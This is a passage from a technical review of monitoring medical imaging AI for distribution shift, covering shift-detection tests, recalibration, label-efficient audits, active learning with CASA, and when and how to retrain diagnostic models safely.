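Together, the output-based and feature-based tests detected almost every shift. Their detection rates differed more with fewer scans. In windows of 250 mammography examinations, the output-based test detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while feature-based tests detected at least 80%, except one that used an untrained network.

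The study counted every detected shift as a success, whether or not it harmed the model, so the extra 55 percentage points of detection don't amount to an equal gain in protection. Badea and colleagues' experiments suggest that scanner changes are often harmless when they leave the scores almost the same. The mammography model also graded breast density, not cancer, so the 25% might not apply to a cancer detector like Mia, whose recall rate more than doubled after the software upgrade in Aberdeen. Harmless changes still matter for identifying the cause, though, because the method can't rule out a change in the images if it can't detect one.

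Combining the tests caused few additional false alarms, except on mammograms, where the rate was somewhat higher because small random samples of scores can differ by chance.

### Why networks trained without labels worked better

A feature-based test depends on the encoder, the network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Roschewitz and colleagues compared an untrained network, one trained to recognize objects in everyday photographs, the diagnostic model itself, and two networks trained without labels. One of these two learned from everyday photographs and the other from medical images of the same type as the test images.

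The networks trained without labels were the best at detecting covariate shift. They reliably detected changes such as a fall in the share of women in one chest X-ray collection from 44% to 25%. Neither the diagnostic model's features nor those of the network trained to recognize objects revealed that change, even in large windows.

This happens because the networks have to learn different things. A pneumonia model needs to recognize pneumonia, so it can discard whatever doesn't help, such as signs of the patient's sex or the make of the scanner. The networks trained without labels used SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give those copies similar features and to give different images different features. To do this, the network has to keep many of the details that distinguish one image from another, including some unrelated to disease.

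A network trained on everyday photographs does as well as one trained on medical images, and in some cases better. The reason is less obvious, and the result surprised Roschewitz and colleagues too. It makes the method much easier to use, because a hospital can download such a network and doesn't have to train anything.

A reviewer asked whether these features might miss some characteristics altogether, since different encoders detected shifts at different rates. The reply was that all the networks trained without labels detected covariate shift better than the others. They could still miss some changes, though. SimCLR teaches a network to ignore the alterations it uses to make the copies, so the network could also learn to ignore a scanner change that resembles one of them. The test then keeps only the 32 combinations of features that vary most, so it can miss shifts in the rest, as Badea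 and colleagues' test did.

Koch and colleagues found MMD weaker than a classifier test on retinal photographs, but they trained a new network for each comparison and suspect that this kind of training is less well understood than training an ordinary classifier. Roschewitz and colleagues used an already trained network, so the two results don't conflict. Koch and colleagues' finding is evidence against learning the comparison from a small batch of scans, not against comparing features in general.

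### How often the method was right

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method by resampling chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to create shifts of known types, with 200 random draws for each. The two versions of the study use different collections and give somewhat different figures:

| Type of shift | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | 85% with 500 images, 95% with 1,000 | 91% with 500 images |
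| Covariate shift | 89% with 500 images (scanners or sites only) | 87% with 500 images (scanners, sites or sex) |
| Both at once | 85% with 1,000 images | 75% with 500 images |

(For mammograms, 250 examinations of four images each took the place of 500 images. The 75% is for changes in sex and prevalence together.)

Retinal photographs were the easiest. In the 2024 version, the method identified changes of site correctly every time with only 250 images, probably because the sites differed so much. One collection had high-quality images, and others included phone photographs. Combined changes of scanner and prevalence in chest X-rays and mammograms were the hardest. With 1,000 images, the method identified them correctly 77% of the time for the Spanish X-rays and 79% for mammograms.

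The method had to choose among only a few types of shift, and every simulated shift belonged to one of them, but real shifts may not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a shift can change both the images and the relation between image and diagnosis, so that correcting for either one alone won't work. It also treats a new machine as a change in how the same disease looks on a scan, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues treat it as covariate shift. The method has no separate category for a change in how disease looks, so it would report covariate shift in both cases. But the old probabilities of disease still apply to the new images only under covariate shift in the strict sense.

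Another reviewer fairly objected that the study had not shown the value of identifying the type of shift, because it never used the result to choose a correction. The X-ray experiment showed that the wrong correction does harm, but nobody has yet tested how much better a hospital would do if it identified the shift before correcting for it.

### A new scanner or different patients

The method can't tell a new scanner from a change in the mix of patients, because both are covariate shift. The second and third causes in the first table would both produce this result, but one needs no correction and the other needs lower scores. If a clinic took on more patients with shadows of every kind and then aligned its scores, the number of flags would fall from 310 back to 170, and the clinic would miss patients whom the model had been right to flag.

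Image headers and patient records can often show whether a shift came from a new scanner or a change in disease, as the headers did in Aberdeen. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend using these records alongside the method but not on their own, partly because records can't reveal a change in prevalence.

### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration can replace retraining if the model still ranks patients correctly. It does after pure prevalence shift, because ill and healthy patients look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. The hospital can recalibrate the scores with the formula above, but it should also review the rule that turns scores into decisions and the way it measures performance. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists all three as stages where a changed prevalence matters. A doctor who treats patients with at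 least a 50% chance of pneumonia would order more tests for someone with the shadow before the epidemic, when the chance was 47%, and start treatment during it, when the chance was 77%.

After a scanner change, recalibration is enough only if the model still ranks images well, because alignment never changes the order of one scanner's scores. Roschewitz and colleagues' models met this condition, with an AUC of about 0.89 on all four makes of mammography machine and about 0.98 on the tissue images. A peer reviewer doubted that it holds in general, since manufacturers use different X-ray filters, detectors and image processing. The team replied that a network's ability to distinguish cancer from healthy tissue often carries over to new equipment, as it had in their own tests.

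Those tests show that alignment works when the shift preserves the ranking of the images, but they don't measure how often that happens. The ranking probably held in Aberdeen, but not at the hospital where the AUC of Guan and Zhou's tumour model fell by about 0.25. Aligning the scores there would have produced the expected number of flags, many of them on the wrong images, and a chart of the flag rate would have shown nothing unusual.

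The people behind these methods also have a commercial interest in them. Kheiron Medical Technologies, which made Mia, is a listed affiliation on the alignment study, and a company that sells one product to many sites would benefit from a correction that needs no local labels. Ben Glocker, an author of both studies, worked part-time for Kheiron and for another medical AI company, HeartFlow, when the 2024 version appeared, and held a research chair named after Kheiron. The 2025 version lists him as a part-time employee of DeepHealth. The team has published its code and the alignment study's model scores, so other researchers can check the alignment. The British and Hungarian test mammograms are under commercial licences and not public, which makes it harder to check whether the ranking would hold for a different model.

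## Adapting to new scanners on a limited labelling budget

Recalibration can't repair a model that ranks the new scans badly. Fixing it takes expert labels, and which scans the experts should read depends on what the labels are for. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* suggests sending the cases with the most uncertain predictions, because models often do worst on them. These cases help with training and with noticing trouble early, but they would make the error rate look higher than it is. To measure accuracy, a hospital needs a random sample, or one in which it knows every scan's chance of selection.

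### Finding a new scanner in a stream of scans

*Continual Active Learning Using Pseudo-Domains for Limited Labelling Resources* (Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called CASA that flags distribution shift, requests labels and retrains the model. CASA recognizes a new scanner by the style of its images and ignores the image headers because they record scanner settings inconsistently.

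To measure style, CASA uses a network trained on other images, which responds to many visual patterns at many positions in a scan. For each pair of patterns i and j, it calculates:

G_ij = (1/NM) × sum over positions of f_i × f_j

Here f_i is the response to pattern i at a position, N is the number of patterns and M is the number of positions. Suppose there are two patterns and four positions, with responses of (2, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 3, 0). The products at each position add up to 5, so G for this pair is 5/8. Shuffling the four positions in the same way for both patterns does not change G, so G describes the texture of the scan and ignores where the heart or a tumour lies. CASA then condenses all the G values into 30 numbers per scan.

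The rest works as follows:

1. Train the model on labelled scans from one scanner, and keep 128 of them in a training memory.
2. Compare each new scan's style with the groups of scans already known. It belongs to the nearest group if it lies within twice the average distance of that group's stored scans from the centre.
3. If it fits no group, put it in a holding area. Once ten scans are waiting there, look for a set in which every pair is similar. These scans become a new group, and experts label all of them. Discard any scan that waits too long without joining a group.
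4. If the scan belongs to a known group, send it to an expert unless the group has finished training. A group has finished when the model's average performance on its latest labelled scans passes a fixed mark.
5. Store the labelled scans in the memory, which gives each group an equal share. A new scan normally replaces the most similar one in its group.
6. Continue training the model on scans drawn from the memory, so that it practises on old scanners as well as new ones.

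Step 4 checks performance using the model's answer from before it trained on the scan, so each label also helps measure accuracy on unseen scans. If a new scanner doesn't reduce accuracy, labelling stops soon after the group forms. But once a group is finished, CASA sends no more of its scans to an expert, so it would miss a later fall in accuracy there.

### Results on heart, lung and brain scans

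Perkonigg and colleagues tested CASA on streams of images in which scanners from different sources appeared one after another. Experts could label at most a tenth of each stream, which was about 430 heart MRI slices, 88 lung CT slices or 189 brain MRI scans. One comparison method labelled every tenth scan, and another labelled scans on which the network's answers varied when the researchers switched off random parts of it.

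The table shows averages over five runs. The heart model outlines the heart's chambers and muscle, and its Dice score measures the overlap with an expert's outline, from 0 to 1. The lung model finds nodules, and its average precision, also from 0 to 1, summarizes how well it finds them without false detections. The brain model estimates a person's age and is scored by its average error in years, so lower is better.

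| Scanner, in order of appearance | Scans in stream | Before adapting | Every tenth scan | Most uncertain scans | CASA | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart: Siemens | 614 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Heart: GE | 720 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Heart: Philips | 2,206 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Heart: Canon | 758 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
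| Lung: GE, smooth reconstruction | 136 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Lung: GE, sharp reconstruction | 166 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Lung: Siemens | 102 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Lung: second collection | 479 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Brain: Philips 1.5 tesla | 52 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Brain: Siemens 1.5 tesla | 190 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
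| Brain: Philips 3 tesla | 146 | 11.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| Brain: Siemens 3 tesla | 1,504 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 12.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

(In each task, the first scanner is the one used for the initial training.)

CASA did best of the three selection methods on every scanner except the original heart scanner, where the differences were tiny. Its advantage was clearest on the brain scans, where labelling every tenth scan nearly doubled the error on the original scanner, from 6.4 to 11.9 years. CASA avoided this catastrophic forgetting, which Ong and colleagues had worried about.

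Some of the other gains are less certain. On the Canon heart scans, CASA's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.16) that its lead over the uncertainty method is only weak evidence that it works better. The lung test sets for the second and third scanners contained only 26 and 18 images.

The result on the second lung collection was poor for a different reason, because its nodules averaged 6.0 mm across, compared with 8.3 mm in the other scans. Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with an earlier version of the method, which they tested with every scan labelled in *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging*. They note that by design it doesn't detect changes in the lesions themselves. CASA also groups scans by style, so it balances its memory across scanners but can still leave small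 nodules underrepresented.

That study also shows how much accuracy depends on the starting model. It used the same collection of heart scans but a different network, which scored 0.76 on Canon scans before any adaptation. CASA's network started at 0.34 and reached only 0.68 with its share of 430 labels. A hospital may therefore gain more by choosing a model that works well on unfamiliar scanners than by choosing the best scans to label.

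### Spending too early

CASA's worst failure in the heart experiment was running out of labels. With a budget of a twentieth of the stream, about 215 slices, it used all its labels before the first Canon slice arrived, so it could not adapt properly to the scanner where adaptation was most needed. Labelling every twentieth slice worked better because it spread the budget over the whole stream. Even with a budget of a tenth of the stream, CASA ran out of labels before the Canon slices arrived in one of the five runs.

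One reason is that the groups did not match the scanners. CASA formed six to eight groups for four scanners, and in one run four of the groups mixed GE and Philips slices. Perkonigg and colleagues suggest increasing the labelling budget as more scans arrive. A hospital usually knows when it will install a new machine, so it could also reserve part of the budget for that date.

The order of the scans matters too. In a shuffled stream where all four scanners appeared throughout, labelling every tenth slice gave a Dice score of 0.75 on Canon, compared with 0.65 for CASA. CASA depends on unfamiliar scans arriving close together, as they do when a hospital replaces a machine. In a department that uses many types of scanner at once, labelling every tenth scan may be the better choice.

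*Continual Active Learning for Efficient Adaptation of Machine Learning Models* (Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and Langs, 2021) reports a smaller experiment in which CASA was tested on brain age prediction with three scanners and a budget of 340 labels. CASA used only 91 to 112 labels, and its errors on the three scanners were 6.2, 6.7 and 5.9 years. Labelling every fifth scan used all 340 and gave errors of 6.3, 8.1 and 5.6 years. CASA therefore did better on the rarest scanner and slightly worse on the most common one, with no more than a third of the labels. It lost this advantage when its memory held 64 scans instead of 128.

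### Later ways of choosing scans

In *Continual Deep Active Learning for Medical Imaging*, Daniel, Verdelho and colleagues (2025) built a successor to CASA and compared the two on heart scans from five hospitals. With 108 labelled slices and a small memory, the new method had a Dice score of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for CASA. Across nine combinations of budget and memory size, the gain ranged from nothing to 0.02. They tried up to 128 settings of their own method for each combination but only one setting of CASA, so the search may explain part of the gain.

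The more useful comparison is with a model trained on each hospital in turn, with no memory of earlier scans. It used labels for all 4,322 slices and scored 0.55, well below CASA with 108 labels. A hospital that retrains only on its newest scans can therefore label every slice and still get a worse model. Daniel and colleagues also tried diagnosing heart disease instead of outlining the heart, but neither method was usable for that task, with F1 scores of about 0.1.

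Outlining an organ takes an expert much longer than marking a few points. *EviATTA* (Chen, George and colleagues, 2026) uses only five marked points on each selected image. The method picks the images that look least like the training data, then the points where the outline is most ambiguous. It adapted a general-purpose outlining model to six image collections, including children's brain tumours, fetal ultrasound and prostate MRI. Marking points on 10% of the images raised the Dice score by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.03 for random selection. Doubling the share to 20% added only about 0.006.

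The same study also tested six methods that adapt the model without labels by training it on its own predictions. Five of them made the results worse on at least one dataset. On fetal ultrasound, one lowered the Dice score from 0.74 to 0.68. However, the method with marked points had extra help, because every image came with a box around the target. The researchers drew these boxes from the correct answers, but a hospital would have to pay someone to draw them.

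Adapting a model with a few randomly chosen scans can also make it worse. *Learning What is Worth Learning (2025)* used three labelled scans from the new source to adapt models that outline tumours on MRI. Choosing the three at random worsened results in two of four comparisons. An older selection method improved all four, by 0.02 to 0.06 in Dice score, while 80 labelled scans improved them by 0.08 to 0.22. Most selection methods look for scans that the model is uncertain about and that differ from one another, so that experts don't label near-copies. *Adapting Medical Vision Foundation Models for Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation (2025)* argues that a method should also consider how new each scan is to the model.

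A poor method for selecting which scans to label can require more labels than choosing at random. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, compared eight methods with random choice on four medical image collections, and on each collection at least two were worse than random. At least three methods, including two that pick the scans the model is least sure about, needed fewer labels than random choice on all four. For fetal ultrasound, they estimated that reaching 85% accuracy would take 435 labels with the best method, 684 with random choice and 2,418 with the worst method. They propose finding the best method by running a pilot and fitting a curve to the early results, but their pilots covered 10% to 30% of runs that continued until every image had a label. For fetal ultrasound, 30% is about 2,100 images, far more than the 435 the best method needed.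 None of their experiments included a distribution shift, which could change the ranking of the methods.

### An audit before retraining

Before paying for any of this, a hospital can buy a smaller set of labels to find out whether the model has got worse. The standard calculation, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out, is:

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / (L² × P)

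S is the expected sensitivity, L is the margin of error on either side, P is the prevalence, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, the part without P is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 patients with the disease. A random sample has to be large enough to contain them:

| Prevalence | Scans to label |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 550 |
| 10% | about 1,380 |
| 0.8%, as in the Scottish screening data | about 17,300 |

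The Aberdeen service screened about 18,600 women a year, so this audit would cover eleven months of screening. Measuring specificity takes far fewer screens, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. About 140 random screens are enough to measure a specificity of 0.90 to within 0.05.

If sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.85, an audit of 138 cancers will show a statistically significant fall only about half the time. A smaller audit can still detect larger falls. With a margin of error of 0.10, the hospital needs 35 cancers, or 4,300 screens, and would detect a fall to 0.70 almost nine times in ten.

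Audits that count all patients together can look more precise than they are. Luis and colleagues planned for at least 400 X-rays in each group, using the same formula with an assumed proportion of 0.5. With 400 X-rays, the margin of error for how often readers agree with a product is at most 0.05. But if 5% of the X-rays show a particular finding, only 20 of the 400 do, and the margin for sensitivity is about 0.13.

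### Labelling more of the high-scoring scans

Most cancers have high scores, so a hospital can find them with fewer labels by sampling high-scoring scans more heavily. It then has to correct for the uneven sampling by giving each labelled scan a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a service has 100,000 screens, 800 of them with cancer, and the model flags 720 of the 800:

| Score | Screens | Cancers | Labels bought | Weight | Cancers expected in the sample |
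|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 10,000 | 720 | 1,000 | 10 | 72 |
| Just below it | 10,000 | 72 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 21.6 |
| Lower | 80,000 | 8 | 3,000 | 26.7 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the last column by the weights gives 720, 72 and 8 cancers, so on average the audit recovers the true sensitivity of 0.90. It achieves a margin of about 0.05 with 7,000 labels instead of 17,300. Most of the labels still go to scans the model did not flag, because sensitivity depends on how many cancers the model missed.

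Leaving the lowest group out of the audit can hide a fall in sensitivity, even though a sample from that group will usually contain no cancer. Suppose a new scanner causes 80 cancers that the model would have flagged to drop into the lowest group. True sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80, but an audit without that group would estimate 720/792, or 0.91, before the change and 640/712, or 0.90, after it. With 3,000 labels in the lowest group, the hospital should expect to find about three cancers there after the change, each representing 27 in the group, which is enough to make the fall visible.

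*Low-Shot Validation (2021)* points out that this kind of sampling works well only with a good estimate of each scan's chance of being positive. Its method collects labels in batches and uses each batch to recalibrate the scores before choosing the next. That seems sensible after a scanner change, when the old calibration may no longer hold.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) measured how many labels can be saved when estimating a model's overall error rate. The method divides cases into groups and, within each group, samples more of the cases the model is likely to get wrong. On images of handwritten digits, where the model made few errors, 100 labels chosen this way were worth about 900 random ones. On a table of breast cancer measurements, heavier sampling without the groups was slightly worse than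 random, and adding the groups made it 1.65 times as efficient. On a credit card dataset, the method was 1.42 times as efficient as random sampling. The savings are large when errors are rare and the model's scores help identify them, and modest otherwise.

A second model can reduce the number of labels further. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the second model's predictions for every case and corrects them with a few true labels. Suppose the second model predicts that the diagnostic model is wrong on 6% of 10,000 scans. Experts label a random 500 of them and find errors in 9%, where the second model had also predicted 6%. Adding the 3-point difference to the prediction for all 10,000 scans gives a corrected estimate of 9%. A poor second model doesn't bias this estimate, because the labelled scans reveal its mistakes, and a better one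 makes the estimate more precise. The paper's method also concentrates labelling on the cases that reduce the remaining uncertainty most, rather than choosing them at random as in this example.

### Labels from radiology reports

Radiologists already write a report on almost every scan, so a hospital can check the AI's answers against those reports without extra labelling. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that this approach was fairly common because it is simple, although ten interviewees were not monitoring their AI at all.

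Software can extract findings from thousands of reports, but when a finding is rare, even a low error rate can greatly distort the imaging model's measured sensitivity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a finding, and the model flags 45 of them and 10% of the other patients. If the software labels all 50 correctly but also marks 2% of the others as having the finding, it adds 19 false cases, of which the model flags about two. The model's measured sensitivity is then 47/69, or 68%, instead of the true 90%.

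The rate of these mistakes can also change. If the department adopts a new report template that raises the software's false labels from 2% to 4%, the measured sensitivity drops to 55%, even though the AI and the patients have not changed. The hospital would then pay for retraining to fix a problem in its text software, and retraining on the same labels would teach the model those mistakes.

Reports can also hide a fall in the AI's sensitivity if radiologists saw its answers before writing them. Suppose the AI finds 80 of 100 fractures, and radiologists find 16 of the 20 it missed. The reports contain 96 fractures, so the AI's measured sensitivity is 83%, close to the true 80%. After a scanner change, the AI finds only 60. If radiologists have come to rely on it and now catch only 20 of the 40 it missed, the reports contain 80 fractures and the measured sensitivity is 75%. True sensitivity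 has fallen by 20 points, but measured sensitivity has fallen by only 8. If the radiologists had accepted every answer, the measured sensitivity would be 100%.

An independent reading avoids this. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a detector of bleeding in the skull at a British teleradiology company. Thirty radiologists looked at the original scan before they saw the report or the AI's output, and none audited their own reports. This takes expert time, but even a few hundred such readings could show whether report labels have become too favourable to the AI.

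Some programmes recheck only the cases where the AI and the existing label disagree. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, a study of diabetic eye screening, recommends rechecking about 5% of these. This finds wrong labels with few rechecks, but for a yes-or-no diagnosis it can only raise the AI's measured accuracy, because each recheck either confirms the label or changes it to the AI's answer. Cases where the AI and the label are both wrong are never rechecked.

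If the AI reports scans without a radiologist, routine reporting no longer provides radiologists' labels. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should then read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal. Missed findings are rare among these X-rays, so the sample has to be large. If 0.5% of them contain a serious finding, a sample of 200 has more than a one-in-three chance of including no such cases.

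## A hospital mortality model retrained when an alarm sounds

A hospital that has labels still has to decide when to retrain with them. Subasri and colleagues retrained their model when a shift alarm sounded, and tested this rule on records from 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals. The model uses health records rather than images. Starting a day after admission, it predicts daily whether the patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks, using 91 inputs such as blood tests and transfusions.

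The same alarm works unchanged in imaging because it uses only the model's scores, and retraining can go wrong in the same ways. But the hospital learns after two weeks, at no cost, whether each prediction was right, whereas a breast screening service can wait years for its labels.

### How the alarm triggers retraining

Subasri and colleagues trained the model on patients from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. On each day of the simulation, the procedure was:

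1. Collect the model's scores for patients from the previous 14 days.
2. Compare them with the scores of a reference set, using an MMD test.
3. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, retrain the model on recent patients whose outcomes are known.

They chose this output-based test after trying several alternatives on artificial shifts, such as random noise added to the records. On real shifts, it raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, but not when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. The output-based test found no shift when the team compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier patients, but with the 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

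The alarm responds to any detectable shift, whether or not the shift harms the model's performance. In the study's first preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues defined a harmful shift as any statistically significant one. One of their "harmful" shifts, towards patients aged 45 to 64, came with no fall in AUC. Other shifts did reduce performance in particular groups. After the change in one of the blood tests, the AUC for patients with diseases of the nervous system fell by 0.26.

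### Alarms compared with a fixed schedule

The team compared three policies: never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, and retraining after an alarm. Retraining after an alarm gave better results than the other two, though the article itself doesn't report how much better it was than retraining at fixed intervals.

The best p-value threshold was 0.01, with 1,000 hospital stays in each test. A strict threshold makes sense when each alarm triggers retraining, because testing daily over the simulation's 550 days would raise about 27 false alarms at the 5% level and five or six at the 1% level.

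The best amount of training data is less clear. The published article reports the best results from "updating every 120 days" with data from the previous 60 days, to allow for delays in getting labels. This is hard to reconcile with updates triggered by an alarm, and none of the fixed schedules was that long. In the preprint, Subasri and colleagues describe separate settings for how many days of data to train on, from 7 to 270, and how old those data can be. They found that data up to 60 days old worked about as well as fresh data. The article's figures therefore probably mean 120 days of training data with a 60-day gap before the update. A hospital that copied the settings from the article could easily get this wrong.

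The comparison also favours the alarm. The team tried different values for the threshold, the number of stays per test, the amount and age of the data, and the length of training. They describe no separate period for this tuning, so they appear to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months they used to judge the result. If ten settings are equally good and chance moves the measured AUC of each by about 0.02, the best of the ten will look about 0.03 better than it is. The fixed schedules had only four intervals to choose from, so picking the best one would inflate their result less. A fairer test would choose every setting on data from before 2019 and then run each policy once.

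The 18 months also included only one pandemic, and settings that suit a sudden wave of a new disease may not suit a gradual change in patients or a new scanner. Subasri and colleagues say that each new task needs its own settings.

### The reported gain of 0.44

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining after alarms raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with the frozen model. This figure is too large to believe. On test patients from 2019 and 2020, the AUC for the five groups of diagnoses they describe ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. If the retrained model had reached 0.87, the frozen one would have been at 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Even if the retrained model had been perfect, with an AUC of 1, the frozen one would have been at only 0.56.

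The frozen model might have done worse in the pandemic months than over the whole test period, but if it had almost completely stopped working, that would have been the study's main finding. It would also be strange for the test on the whole pandemic period to find no shift. The study's other improvements, from training on several hospitals, were 0.04 or 0.05, so a misplaced decimal point is possible. Neither the preprint nor York University's press release, *New research finds specific learning strategies can enhance AI model effectiveness* (2025), gives a figure that would settle the question. The reported p-value of .007 doesn't help, because it concerns whether there was any gain, not how large it was.

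The study is therefore reasonable evidence that retraining can outperform a frozen model when the patient population changes suddenly, but it gives no usable estimate of the gain. It is weaker evidence that retraining when an alarm sounds works better than retraining on a fixed schedule.

### Other evidence on when to retrain

Studies outside medicine suggest that whether to retrain at every alarm depends mostly on the cost of retraining. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) found that retraining after every detected shift works well when retraining is cheap, but leads to far too much retraining when it is expensive. Shift tests don't take this cost into account, and it isn't obvious which significance level would suit a given cost.

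Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a more cautious policy, which retrains only if a test has detected a shift, enough labels have arrived, and those labels show that performance has fallen. If only the shift test is positive, the policy alerts a person and keeps the current model. They had predicted that this policy would never be meaningfully worse than simpler ones, and would be clearly better when labels were scarce or retraining was expensive.

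The prediction was wrong. On 13 streams of data, the policies that retrained often did best when the cost of retraining was low. When the cost was higher, the cautious policy beat all three alternatives (retraining on every detection, retraining periodically and never retraining) on four streams, and only within a limited range of costs. On the artificially altered streams, where the researchers knew when the change began, the cautious policy retrained too early one eighth to one third as often as the policy that reacted to every detection. But waiting for labels also has drawbacks, and the cautious policy's overall score was lower on most of those streams.

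Retraining a medical imaging model is expensive, which favours the cautious policy of waiting until labels show a fall in performance. But Subasri and colleagues designed their rule for cases where labels arrive too late for that. An imaging department can avoid choosing between the two by paying experts to read a small batch of images after an alarm.

### How retraining can make a model worse

The most familiar danger of retraining is catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model flags any spot brighter than 50. On the old scanner, tumours have a brightness of 60 and healthy tissue 40, so the model is always right. On the new scanner, tumours have a brightness of 40 and healthy tissue 20, so it misses every tumour. Retraining on new scans alone moves the cut-off to 30. The model is then always right on the new scanner but flags all healthy tissue on the old one. A neural network can learn a different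 rule for each scanner, but only if its training scans include both.

In the Toronto study, a model's performance at academic hospitals fell consistently as the team trained it further on more and more data from community hospitals. A health system that retrains one shared model on data from the site where the alarm sounded could likewise reduce the model's performance at its other sites.

A retrained model can also overfit, which means learning accidental details of the training cases. If a new mammography machine has imaged only 12 cancers, most of them at one clinic, the model may learn to associate that clinic's marker in the corner of the image with cancer. The risk grows with the number of passes through the same data. The Toronto team tried 1, 5 and 10 passes and found that more passes made the model worse over time.

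Retraining is also the wrong response to a fault. If a software error sends the model images with inverted colours, an alarm is correct, but a model retrained on them will be worse once someone fixes the error. Sadeghian and colleagues include a way to return to the old version partly for this reason.

The mortality model's warnings can also change the outcomes it is later retrained on. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with certain blood results would die under ordinary care, and that doctors get a warning for any risk above 30%. The warnings lead to better care, and only 20 die. A model retrained on these outcomes would estimate the risk for such patients at 20% and stop warning doctors, and deaths would go back up to 40. The labels are correct, but they describe patients whom the model has already helped. Subasri and colleagues name feedback loops as a risk, but their simulation could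 not show one because no doctor acted on the predictions.

In imaging, wrong labels are the more likely problem, because radiologists who trust the model repeat some of its misses in their reports. Most of the wrongly labeled scans are ones the model already scores too low, so each round of retraining on the reports reinforces the same mistake. Independent readings avoid this as long as some of them cover scans the model did not flag.

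Subasri and colleagues also tried retraining only on patients whom the model had flagged, and only on those for whom it had been right. Both did worse than retraining on all patients. A hospital that gets biopsy results only for flagged patients would have training data much like the first set.

### Testing the new version on old and new scans

Because of these dangers, a retrained model needs to be tested before release. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability* describes a simple protocol for doing this with a model that detects antibiotic-resistant bacteria from mass spectrometry. Staff retrain the model every six months and whenever an alert goes off, and release the new version only if its AUC on recent data is at least as high as the current version's.

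The mortality model's alert depends on labels and goes off when any of four performance measures misses its target, but the targets are at the model's current performance. If they match it exactly, chance alone would push each measure below its target about half the time, so alerts would be almost constant. The release test uses only recent data, so it can't detect forgetting.

This table, with invented numbers, shows why that matters. It compares the sensitivity of three versions of a model at the same specificity, in a hospital that still takes half its scans on the old machine:

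| Version | Old scanner | New scanner | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Retrained on new scans only | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Retrained on old and new scans | 90% | 86% | 88% |

Testing only on new scans would lead the hospital to choose the version in the second row, which is no better overall than its current model. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes a "retention" measure of how well each updated model performs on the dataset from the previous step. In a toy example, two models do equally well on current data at every step, but one loses much more of its performance on the earlier data.

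According to *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, developers who refine a model should repeat every test they ran before its original release. The old scans in those tests must be ones the model has never trained on, so a hospital can't test on the scans it mixed into the retraining data to prevent forgetting.

Comparing two versions on the same scans takes fewer labels than testing each on different scans, because only the scans on which they disagree matter. Suppose the hospital has 200 scans with cancer. The new version catches 14 that the old one missed, and misses 4 that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. The new version's sensitivity is 5 percentage points higher, a difference that would not be statistically significant if each version had read a different set of 200 cancers.

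Pathology departments can also scan the same glass slide twice. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* suggests running some slides through both the old and new systems and comparing the model's answers. The old slides already have diagnoses, so this also produces labelled images from a new scanner before it goes into use. Radiology departments can't do this with X-rays or CT without exposing patients to radiation a second time.

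Even a version that passes these tests may fail in use. Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users first and go back to the old one if it does worse, which they call a canary release. Sadeghian and colleagues included a two-stage canary release in their policy. When the penalty for retraining was as low as that for a single wrong prediction, the policy scored better without the canary release on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trial period delayed useful updates. Hospitals have much more to lose from a bad update, but the trial needs labels to show which version is better, so in breast screening it could last for years. Running the new version on stored scans with known outcomes is a more practical check, and the hospital should keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

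### From an alarm to a retrained imaging model

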